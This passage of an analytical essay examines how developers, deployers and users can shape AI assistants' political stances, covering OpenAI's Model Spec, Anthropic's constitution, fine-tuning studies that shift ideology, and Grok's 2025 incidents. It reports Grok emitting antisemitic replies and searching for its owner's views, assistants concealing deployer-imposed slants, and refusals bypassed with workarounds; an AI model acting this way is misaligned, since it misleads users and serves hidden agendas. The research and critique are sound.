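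A root rule limits this by forbidding the model to help manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. It will write a speech for a general audience but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities. OpenAI applies the rule even to people who ask to be persuaded themselves. For example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters gives his details, says he leans towards Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. The model may offer information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but it may not tailor the persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the target. The rule also denies honest users help that they could freely ask of a friend.

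Under these rules, the charity can tell the model to favour rent caps, but it probably can't tell it to work out each visitor's fears and build the argument around them. The charity must also follow OpenAI's usage policies, a separate set of terms for customers. OpenAI notes in the Spec that these policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Whether an advice page that favours caps amounts to lobbying is debatable, and the chain of command doesn't resolve that question. A deployer's instruction can therefore outrank every default in the Spec and still break the deployer's contract with OpenAI.

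OpenAI places further limits on itself in the products it sells directly to the public, such as ChatGPT. Customisation and personalisation in these products should never override any principle above the guideline level, except for legal compliance. Objectivity is a user-level principle, which ranks above guidelines, so a remark saved in memory should not be able to bias an answer about politics. The Center for Information Technology Policy's audit suggests that ChatGPT does not fully meet this standard, since its answers leaned slightly towards the user's party when memory was on. OpenAI has also committed not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. It encourages deployers to accept the same limits but does not require them to.

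The October 2026 version adds several pages on the use of context. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request, and should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also makes a slant in the answer harder to notice. A landlord who doesn't see that the assistant used last month's remark about her flat has no reason to ask for an answer without it.

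### What the user finds out

OpenAI has the model treat the text of system and developer messages as private by default. The model can tell a user which model it is and what tools it has, but it should not repeat its instructions or paraphrase them closely enough for someone to reconstruct them. It should also avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and uses it to answer questions without showing it to customers.

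However, when higher-level instructions materially change an answer, the assistant must not apply them silently in a way that would mislead the user. OpenAI gives the example of a deployer who allows only metric units and a user who asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should tell the user that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that the deployer has explicitly marked as confidential.

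These rules are harder to apply to political stances than to units such as kilometres. Suppose a deployer instructs its assistant to oppose affirmative action, and a student who thinks the assistant is a neutral study aid asks whether universities should practise it. The deployer's instruction outranks the objectivity default, so the assistant may argue against affirmative action. Unless the instruction is marked confidential, the assistant should also avoid misleading her, for example by telling her in general terms that it can only present one side. If the instruction is marked confidential, she has less protection, and the assistant should decline to answer if she asks whether it has been told to take a side. OpenAI treats an outright lie as a last resort, for cases where nothing else would protect information explicitly marked confidential or where the user is clearly acting in bad faith.

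So the student may be able to learn that there is something the assistant won't discuss, but only if she asks, which most people wouldn't think to do. The exception seems designed for things like refund policies and dangerous technical details, where secrecy has an obvious purpose, but its wording also covers a political stance.

When local law requires the model to omit something that the Spec itself doesn't rule out, OpenAI wants the model to indicate in every affected reply what type of information is missing and why. A user would then learn more about an omission ordered by a government than about one ordered by a charity.

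OpenAI gives two reasons for trusting deployers this far. It expects deployers who impose overly restrictive rules to lose out to competitors, and it points out that anyone who wants a transparent assistant can use ChatGPT. Deployers probably do lose users if their assistant refuses to discuss half of what people ask, but I expect competition to do little about a slant that users can't see. The student also has no reason to ask ChatGPT for a second opinion if she believes the first was neutral.

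### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. The difference shows in how Anthropic ranks its three kinds of principal. It asks Claude to trust Anthropic, operators (its word for deployers) and users in roughly that order, but says the order is not strict because users have some protections that no operator can remove.

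Anthropic says Claude should treat an operator's message like one from a relatively trusted employer and follow reasonable instructions without being given a reason, as a new employee would. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Without other information, Claude should treat a user like a relatively trusted adult member of the public. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so a person who writes Claude's prompt and then chats with Claude is both.

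Everyone and everything else is a non-principal, including other people in the conversation, other AI agents, documents and search results. Claude should treat instructions from these sources as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them when deciding what to do for the user, but should not simply carry them out. Anthropic and OpenAI agree almost exactly on this point.

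Operators can change or restrict Claude's defaults and widen or narrow what users may change, but they cannot turn Claude against its users. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should not deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or manipulate them through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions. It may keep a system prompt confidential, but it should not deny having one.

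Anthropic compares Claude's role on contested political topics to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people from every side. By default, Claude should offer balanced information, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinion on hot-button issues to itself. If asked for that opinion, Claude can decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. It should be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold them would recognise. Anthropic also warns against false balance and wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Operators can change these defaults within the usual limits on what operators can do.

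Claude is supposed to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people, and to assess the company's conduct as candidly as anyone else's. This rule resembles OpenAI's ban on pursuing revenue but is broader, since it would also cover a question about AI regulation on which Anthropic has lobbied.

In the rent example, the constitution probably leads to the same first answer as the Spec. A tenants' charity has an obvious and legitimate reason to want an assistant that favours rent caps, so Claude would go along with it. The two can differ when the landlord asks for the case against caps. If the charity has told Claude not to give it, Claude should at least tell her that it can't help with that here, so she can look elsewhere. OpenAI's rule against misleading users would often produce the same reply, but the charity could weaken that rule by marking its instruction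 confidential.

Neither company clearly requires the assistant to announce a stance before anyone asks. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge questions such as whether a one-sided answer from an apparently neutral adviser damages the landlord's interests. She might lose nothing by reading the answer, or she might vote differently because of it, and people disagree about whether changing her vote in this way harms her.

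### Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft

The other large companies' best-known public documents cover much less of this topic. Google's guidelines for the Gemini app describe an assistant that follows the user's directions and doesn't express opinions or beliefs unless the user tells it to, which is close to OpenAI's objectivity default. But the guidelines concern Google's own app, so they don't establish how a charity that builds on Gemini may change the stance its visitors get.

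xAI has taken a different route and, since May 2025, has published system prompts for its assistant, Grok. One of the 2025 prompts contains a short ranking, with xAI's core policies first, then system messages, then user messages. Publishing a prompt gives readers something that a rulebook can't, because they can see the actual instruction. It doesn't show them what xAI did in training, or what a deployer has added.

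When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it stated a goal that Llama should be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. That goal doesn't settle whose instructions prevail when a deployer wants only one side. Meta also let people download the models and train them further, so a deployer who disliked the goal could remove it. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, requires its teams to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't rank the instructions the AI receives, and a landlord can know she is talking to a machine without knowing whose interests it serves.

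Only OpenAI and Anthropic, then, have published enough to compare party by party:

| Party | OpenAI: may it change the stance? | OpenAI: must the user be told? | Anthropic: may it change the stance? | Anthropic: must the user be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, through training and system messages, though it promises to keep ChatGPT objective | It promises transparency about significant changes in ChatGPT | Yes, through training, though its own interests should get no special weight | No general duty to announce a stance |
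| Deployer | Yes, by explicit instruction, within root and system rules | The assistant must not mislead, with an exception for confidential instructions | Yes, unless this turns Claude against the user | The assistant must say what it can't help with, and must not deceive users harmfully |
| User | Yes, by asking, unless the deployer's instructions conflict | Does not arise | Yes, by asking, within the operator's limits | Does not arise |
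| Outside author | Only by informing the assistant | No specific rule on stance | Only by informing the assistant | No specific rule on stance |

### How reliably models obey

In March 2026, OpenAI published its own tests of how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). These are useful because an untested rule is little more than a statement of intent. But OpenAI also writes the rules and trains the models, so outside studies matter too.

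The experiment by Pradhan and colleagues indirectly tests the objectivity default. In their hypothetical framing, the user mentions leaning one way but doesn't explicitly ask for a one-sided answer. A model that followed the October 2025 Spec closely would therefore describe the significant views and mostly leave the verdict to the user. GPT-5.6 Terra nearly always reached a verdict, usually the one the user leaned towards. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely reached one, which fits Anthropic's preference for reticence much better.

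OpenAI put objectivity at a level where a hint from the user is not supposed to override it. A user who states a lean and asks for help is giving only a hint, though GPT-5.6 Terra could be defended on the grounds that such a user is inviting support for that lean. The experiment was not designed to test compliance with the Spec, so it can't show how often the model breaks the rule in ordinary use. It does suggest that the line between explicit and implicit requests is much less clear in the model's behaviour than in the Spec.

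Other researchers have tested the ranking by giving models conflicting instructions. *IHEval* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,538 examples across nine tasks, some with conflicts between levels and some without. Models did markedly worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open model tested resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. *Control Illusion* (Geng and colleagues, 2025) used simple formatting conflicts, where anyone can check which instruction the model followed. Putting an instruction in the system prompt didn't reliably make models follow it over a conflicting one. Models often preferred one kind of formatting and kept to it regardless of who had asked for it.

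Those models are old by now, and developers have since trained models specifically to obey the ranking, which evidently helps a good deal. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers reported that extra training on conflicting instructions raised a small GPT-5 model's average score across a range of tests from about 84% to 94%.

It is less certain that the improvement carries over to viewpoints. A reply is either in capital letters or it isn't, but a reply about rent caps can give the verdict the charity asked for while choosing facts that undermine it. The finding about formatting is also a reason for caution, because a model that prefers one format to another could also prefer one policy to another. If a charity's instruction matches the side the model already favours, the charity may conclude that the model is obeying it when the prompt has made very little difference. A deployer can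 check this by instructing the model to take the opposite side and seeing whether the answers move just as far.

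## Developers: setting a default or pursuing an agenda

If nobody tells an assistant how to handle a question about rent caps, it may argue for caps, argue against them, list considerations or decline to answer. Whatever it does is its default on that question, and the developer's training largely determines it. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls defaults "overridable starting points" for cases where neither the user nor the deployer has stated a preference. A developer pursues an agenda when it uses the assistant to steer people towards an end of its own, such as a sale or an election result.

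The developer's reason for a behaviour distinguishes a default from an agenda better than whether a user can switch the behaviour off. Nobody can switch off OpenAI's ban on tailored political persuasion, yet few people would call the ban an agenda. A slant that any user could remove with one sentence can still serve an agenda, because most users will never write that sentence.

Suppose the assistants of four companies all tell the landlord that rent caps discourage building. One company trained its model to follow the majority of economists on economic questions. A second sells software to property firms. A third belongs to a man who campaigns against rent caps. The fourth has no policy on the subject, and its model picked up this view from a batch of finance examples.

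The company that follows economists has set a default, as long as it keeps to that rule when the economists' answer is inconvenient. If it had decided on its own that caps hurt the poor and trained the model towards that conclusion, it would be steering people, even if it was sincere. The software seller and the campaigner are pursuing agendas if their interests explain the training. The accidental lean is neither a considered default nor an agenda until somebody at the company notices it and decides to leave it alone. All four assistants give the landlord the same answer, so she can't tell the cases apart by reading it.

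### Five ways to move a stance

The bluntest method is to change the training text. In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, who owned Grok's developer, xAI, responded by promising to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge." Filtering or rewriting a corpus is slow, and its effect on any particular question is hard to predict.

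Preference training is more direct because the developer chooses the guidelines for judging answers. Developers can also train a model to follow published principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution, according to *SpecEval* (2025).

Anyone can read such principles, but they don't show how a company applies them. OpenAI describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". Any employee can propose a change to it, dozens have contributed text, and several departments approve the final version. This makes it harder for one person to slip a political preference into the rules, although everyone who approves them works for OpenAI.

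Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of example questions and answers. Adding a line to the house prompt, the developer's own system prompt, is even quicker because it needs no training. The line takes effect as soon as the software starts sending it, and the developer can remove it just as easily.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

In an early demonstration, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), a researcher fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on 31,848 pieces of right-leaning text. The resulting model, "RightWingGPT", scored on the right in all four political tests. The same method produced a "DepolarizingGPT" that scored closer to the centre, so fine-tuning can reduce a political lean as well as create one.

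Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, needed at most 200 harmless-looking examples for fine-tuning. They wrote 200 economics questions and had a model answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The answers were dry and factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians, and every set passed OpenAI's moderation screening. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the resulting models about other subjects, such as criminal justice, medicine and the environment.

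A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left. The shift is the average score after fine-tuning minus the average score before, so a negative number is a move to the right:

| Fine-tuning set | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.135 |
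| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The workplace set is the most worrying of these for an ordinary company, because a company could easily use a similar set to teach a model its house style. It covers hiring, performance reviews and office conflicts, and its only slant is that the answers tend to explain individual problems in structural terms. Fifty of these answers moved GPT-4.1 about 90% as far as 200 left-leaning answers on economics did.

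The shift extended to some everyday topics, including holiday planning and food, while answers to control questions about things like jigsaw puzzles barely changed. The models trained on right-leaning economics also chose "right", "clockwise" and similar directions about 54% of the time, up from 47%. That looks more like word association than politics, and word association may also explain some of the wider effect.

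The fine-tuned models also became less cautious. Graham and colleagues used 85 prompts that invited hard-right views and scored how extreme the replies were, from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 before fine-tuning, 0.28 after the right-leaning economics set and 0.65 after a set of 100 answers about music that favoured country songs. But on prompts that invited hard-left views, the right-leaning economics model's score rose too, from 0.11 to 0.31. The fine-tuning apparently also made it more likely to go along with extreme questions of either kind.

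Putting five of the training examples in a prompt produced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects. A developer who wants to shift an assistant's views on only one topic therefore has a reason to use the prompt.

Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Graham and colleagues take this to mean that the model still associates balanced economics with the right. But GPT-4.1 may have started left of centre, in which case the balanced answers pulled it towards the middle. Either way, a developer could choose its data for fairness and still change the model's politics.

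These figures probably overstate what happens at a large company. The same training moved a smaller open model, Gemma-3, by only −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the rightward one. On an established opinion survey, GPT-4.1's score moved from +0.05 to +0.01 or +0.07, depending on the training set. Large developers train on far more varied data and rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy examples. Graham and colleagues did not test this kind of training.

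The reason the shift spreads is still unclear. Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers what sort of person would write the examples and then answers as that person. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the spread to units inside the network that affect stance on every political topic, and distinguishes them from units that affect just one. A training method based on this distinction reduced the unwanted spread by only 20%.

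The direction can be just as hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model on 99 answers naming Southern US sports teams as its favourites and another on 98 answers naming coastal teams. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead, both moved far from the original on several questions, and in much the same way. Both became more supportive of gun rights and abortion, and both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original had almost always given 9.

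Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to state opinions, which the original model avoided doing, or that training may have made them partly incoherent. When he asked the coastal copy to explain one of its answers on abortion, the response was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." Anyone who tested only the Southern copy on guns could have concluded that its maker was conservative.

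### Grok in 2025

xAI's Grok is the best-documented case of a developer changing an assistant's politics, partly because Grok replies in public on X, Musk's social network. The trouble began in February 2025, when someone at xAI edited the system prompt to stop Grok naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee on its staff and removed the edit. Grok's answers about the two men nevertheless stayed milder in April, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), although xAI said that the prompt hadn't changed. The company may have been using another channel, such as fine-tuning, but nobody outside has shown that it was.

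At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to an xAI statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy*. That day, people who asked about a baseball player's statistics or a picture of a dog received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern. It lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

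Musk had earlier accused South African politicians of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", as SpaceDaily notes, so many people suspected that he was behind the change. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). If that is true, an employee's agenda reached the public through Grok without xAI adopting it. xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts, tightened its review of prompt changes and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team.

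People noticed the May change quickly because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa might have gone unnoticed for months.

Over the weekend of July 4, 2025, xAI added instructions for Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". US senators later wrote to Musk that it had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

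NPR attributed the replies to the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI removed that Tuesday. xAI gave a more specific explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. By removing instructions and rerunning the system, xAI's engineers traced the problem to three lines: a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like an engaging human.

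This explanation fits what happened in the threads, where neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok and it matched their tone. The developer's prompt had in effect let whoever was posting set Grok's viewpoint. Only xAI could run those tests, but it also had an interest in blaming old code rather than the line it had just added on purpose. Someone reading the published prompt might well have missed the old lines, because software had inserted them.

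xAI disabled the replies, removed the old code and published a new prompt. On July 12, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). A prompt can bring out or suppress what a model learned in training, but it doesn't remove it.

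xAI released a new model, Grok 4, late on July 9. Users soon found that when they asked about Israel and Palestine, abortion or immigration, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering, even if they hadn't mentioned him. They could see this because Grok 4 displayed its searches and some of its reasoning. In one test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of the 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

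No line in the prompt told Grok to look up Musk's views. Willison (2025), an independent researcher who reproduced the behaviour, quotes xAI's explanation that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. The computer scientist Talia Ringer had offered a similar explanation in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, suggesting that the model treated a question about its own views as one about its maker's.

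If xAI's account is right, training accidentally produced almost exactly what an owner with an agenda would want. By July 15, xAI had added a prompt line requiring Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI also wrote in the prompt that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works", according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

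### Advertising and other commercial interests

A developer also has commercial reasons to influence its assistant's answers. The developer earns more if the assistant recommends the paid plan, praises an advertiser's product or flatters people into staying longer. On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States on its two cheapest tiers. By August it had extended them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

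In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads don't influence answers. It chooses ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Ads are labelled and kept separate from the answer, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* compares the design to sponsored listings beside search results. During the test, OpenAI keeps ads away from politics and health, so a campaign group can't buy a place under a question about rent caps.

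OpenAI's root rule against pursuing revenue, called "No other objectives", supports this promise, but it restricts only the model's goals, not the company's choices in training. If OpenAI rewarded answers that kept people subscribed, the model could learn to flatter them without having revenue as a goal. OpenAI addresses this separately by saying that it intends to optimise answers for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though it decides which time counts as beneficial.

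Outsiders have little evidence on whether the company keeps these promises. In its announcement, OpenAI cites no outside test of answer independence. It reports no effect on "consumer trust metrics" and says that users rarely dismiss the advertisements, but neither fact shows whether the answers changed. If an assistant's recommendations shifted slightly towards advertisers, people would probably still trust it, because they would have nothing to compare the recommendations with.

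Researchers could fairly easily test whether advertising affects ChatGPT's recommendations. Users on the free tier can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer messages, so researchers could ask the same shopping questions from matched accounts with advertisements on and off. This would detect any influence that entered through the prompt or the conversation, but not a bias in the weights, since both groups use the same model. To find that bias, researchers would have to track how often ChatGPT recommends a brand before and after the brand starts advertising, and compare any change with the trend for similar brands that never advertise.

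### What a lean reveals about intent

Measuring an assistant's lean shows which side its answers favour, but not why. One example is an October 2026 study by Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

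Readers who attribute Grok's Republican recommendations to Musk's politics would, to be consistent, have to attribute GPT's Democratic ones to a plan to elect Democrats. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is objective by default and that the test used the API with a prompt demanding a recommendation. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (in Ukrainian) that the consumer apps declined to answer the same question, though Parikh later got similar recommendations from them with simple workarounds. A forced choice also turns a slight preference into a nearly unanimous result, so the percentages measure how consistent the models are, not how strongly they lean.

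Grok's picks seem to have depended heavily on the web pages it retrieved. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some of the requests to Grok. The lean could therefore come from the weights, the hidden instructions, the choice of search terms or the pages themselves, and the headline figure doesn't distinguish between these sources.

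Outsiders learn much more when they can change one channel and hold the others fixed. New York Times reporters did this in 2025 by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API under different system prompts that xAI had published. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that when asked which side had been more politically violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May prompt and named the left under the July 6 prompt. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without those prompts, gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompts, which someone at xAI wrote, caused the difference.

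xAI may not have intended every result. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). If xAI was trying to move every answer to the right, the leftward shifts were unintended.

Timing and public statements can help show whether a developer is pursuing an agenda. Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, a long-standing concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). An agenda is the most natural explanation, since Musk's complaint, his promise and the new answer are all on record. Few developers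 announce their reasons like this, and a company that wanted to hide an agenda could put it into the training data, where no outsider can run the Times's comparison.

A clean prompt and a lean in the model's answers are therefore both weak evidence about whether the developer was pursuing an agenda. To settle the question for a particular model, an investigator would need the guidelines for preference training, the make-up of the fine-tuning data and a record of who asked for which changes. Developers have all of this information but publish almost none of it.

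Intent also matters less once a developer knows about a lean. OpenAI says that when training accidentally teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec so that they match. Changing the Spec would make an unintended lean an official default.

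## Deployers: customising a stance, and whether users must be told

A deployer can change an assistant's stance by writing a paragraph of instructions, without training anything. The tenants' charity could tell its housing assistant to favour rent caps, and visitors would see the change in its answers within hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both permit this within limits, but they largely let deployers decide how much to tell visitors about it.

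The same prompt can produce open customisation or concealed advocacy, depending on how the product is presented. Customisation is open if users can easily tell whose assistant they are using and which side it takes, as when a campaign's assistant carries the candidate's name. It is concealed advocacy if the product looks like a general adviser but follows hidden instructions, like the apparently neutral study aid told to oppose affirmative action.

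### Church, party, employer, school and shop

Suppose a parish puts an assistant on its website and tells it to answer moral questions from church teaching. A visitor who asks about euthanasia gets roughly what she would hear from the priest. She can't read the prompt, but she wouldn't learn much from it, because she already knows she is on a parish website. If the parish used the same prompt on an advice site for the families of dying patients, and gave that site a neutral name, they would have no way of knowing that a church had shaped the advice.

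Voters expect a party's assistant to argue for the party's candidates, but they may not know how it tries to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. If such an assistant asks a voter friendly questions about her worries and has instructions not to reveal that it is trying to change her mind, she can see the party's logo and still not realise that the conversation is meant to persuade her.

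The same problem is worse at work. Staff know that the company runs the help-desk assistant they consult about pay and leave. But if the company has also told it to discourage people from joining a union, an employee who asks what a union could do for her gets her employer's case against it, in the same tone as an answer about parental leave. She might guess that the answer is slanted, but this is still much closer to concealed advocacy than the parish website is.

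Telling pupils about an AI tutor's stance achieves less than telling adults, because a ten-year-old won't read a notice the way an adult would and can't switch to another tutor. A religious school that parents chose for its religion still has a fair claim to a tutor that shares it, but a state school that buys a tutor without asking what stance it takes has a much weaker claim. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) ask, without answering, whether guardians, schools, providers or regulators should set a tutor's default, and point out that pupils are least able to contest it.

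Customers don't expect a shop's assistant to recommend a rival shop, but one who asks which of the shop's kettles lasts longest probably does expect an honest comparison of them. A secret payment from one manufacturer would betray that expectation. Similarly, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission considers advertising deceptive when it passes for impartial advice.

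A practical test is whether visitors would take the answer differently if they read the instruction. The parish's visitor wouldn't, because they already expect a Christian answer, but the employee would, and so would the customer once a manufacturer is paying. The test is imperfect because visitors assume different things. A tenants' charity may think its name makes its side obvious when half its visitors think it is a public service.

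### How far a prompt moves the answer

In May 2026, Bućan and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote twelve personas of 70 to 250 words, addressed to the model ("You believe..."), and put them where a deployer's instructions go. The personas represented the economic left, the economic right, social libertarians and social authoritarians, each at three strengths. Every model answered a 70-item political questionnaire ten times under each persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers in total.

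The persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. These percentages partly reflect the design, because personas from opposite ends of the political spectrum are bound to spread the answers out. Bućan and colleagues mention an earlier study that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire, in which the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

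On a map with an economic and a social scale, each running from 0 to 100, the personas moved DeepSeek's model by 24 points on average and Moonshot's Kimi K2 by 33, and the other five models fell in between. On a separate scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), the hardline authoritarian persona lowered the average score from about 56 to about 6.

At full strength, the right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points and the left-wing one by 38. Six of the seven models started on the left, so they had further to move to reach the right-wing target. The left-wing persona brought the models slightly closer to its target than the right-wing one did to its own, so the larger shift is not evidence that models adopt right-wing personas more readily.

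In a smaller follow-up, Bućan and colleagues used personas that combined an economic position with a social one. All seven models got closer to the target when it was left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional, than when it was left-wing and traditional, or right-wing and progressive. A Christian socialist party might therefore get a less faithful assistant than a conventional party of the left or right, although the questionnaire itself may link economic and social views. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek's model and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved least, and stayed fairly close to their starting positions when personas combined views on economics and state power.

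Stronger wording didn't always produce more extreme answers either. Five of the seven models' economic answers were less left-wing under the revolutionary persona than under the next milder one. Safety training might explain this, or the models may have reached the limit of what they had learned to express.

A prompt can also change views that the deployer never mentioned. One persona combined right-wing economics with authoritarian government and left out social questions, but every model moved to the traditional side on those too. A party that wants its assistant to be tough on crime should probably also check its answers on social questions such as divorce.

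Outright refusal was rare. When Bućan and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model an explicit option to refuse, it refused on 5 of 420 questions. But all the answers were single labels such as "strongly agree", and a forced choice probably exaggerates how far a model would go in a paragraph of housing advice. Some stances may also be harder to change than others. Alali and colleagues found no prompting technique that changed the models' stances on the oppression of Palestinians, but the techniques they tried put less pressure on a model than a direct instruction from a deployer would.

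A deployer can shift an assistant's answers without specifying a stance, just by describing the audience. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) had six models from 2024 describe 50 groups of people, such as centrists, Buddhists and union leaders. Either the system prompt or the user's message identified the reader as a member of one of these groups. When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the user's message identified the reader instead, the socialist and the nationalist got much the same bland description of centrists.

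For five of the six models, the descriptions depended more on who was reading when the system prompt gave that information than when the user's message did. Neumann and colleagues attribute this to the information's position, but their system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message didn't. That instruction probably explains some of the gap. This hardly matters to a deployer, though, because a well-meaning company might add a similar line, such as "Our readers are union members, so answer with them in mind".

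### What the power is worth

A slanted answer matters more if it changes what people think or do. Several research teams have tested this by acting as the deployer. They wrote the chatbot's instructions, let people talk to it, and measured their opinions before and after.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from UK adults across 19 models and 707 political issues. They instructed each model to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically shifted how strongly people agreed by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

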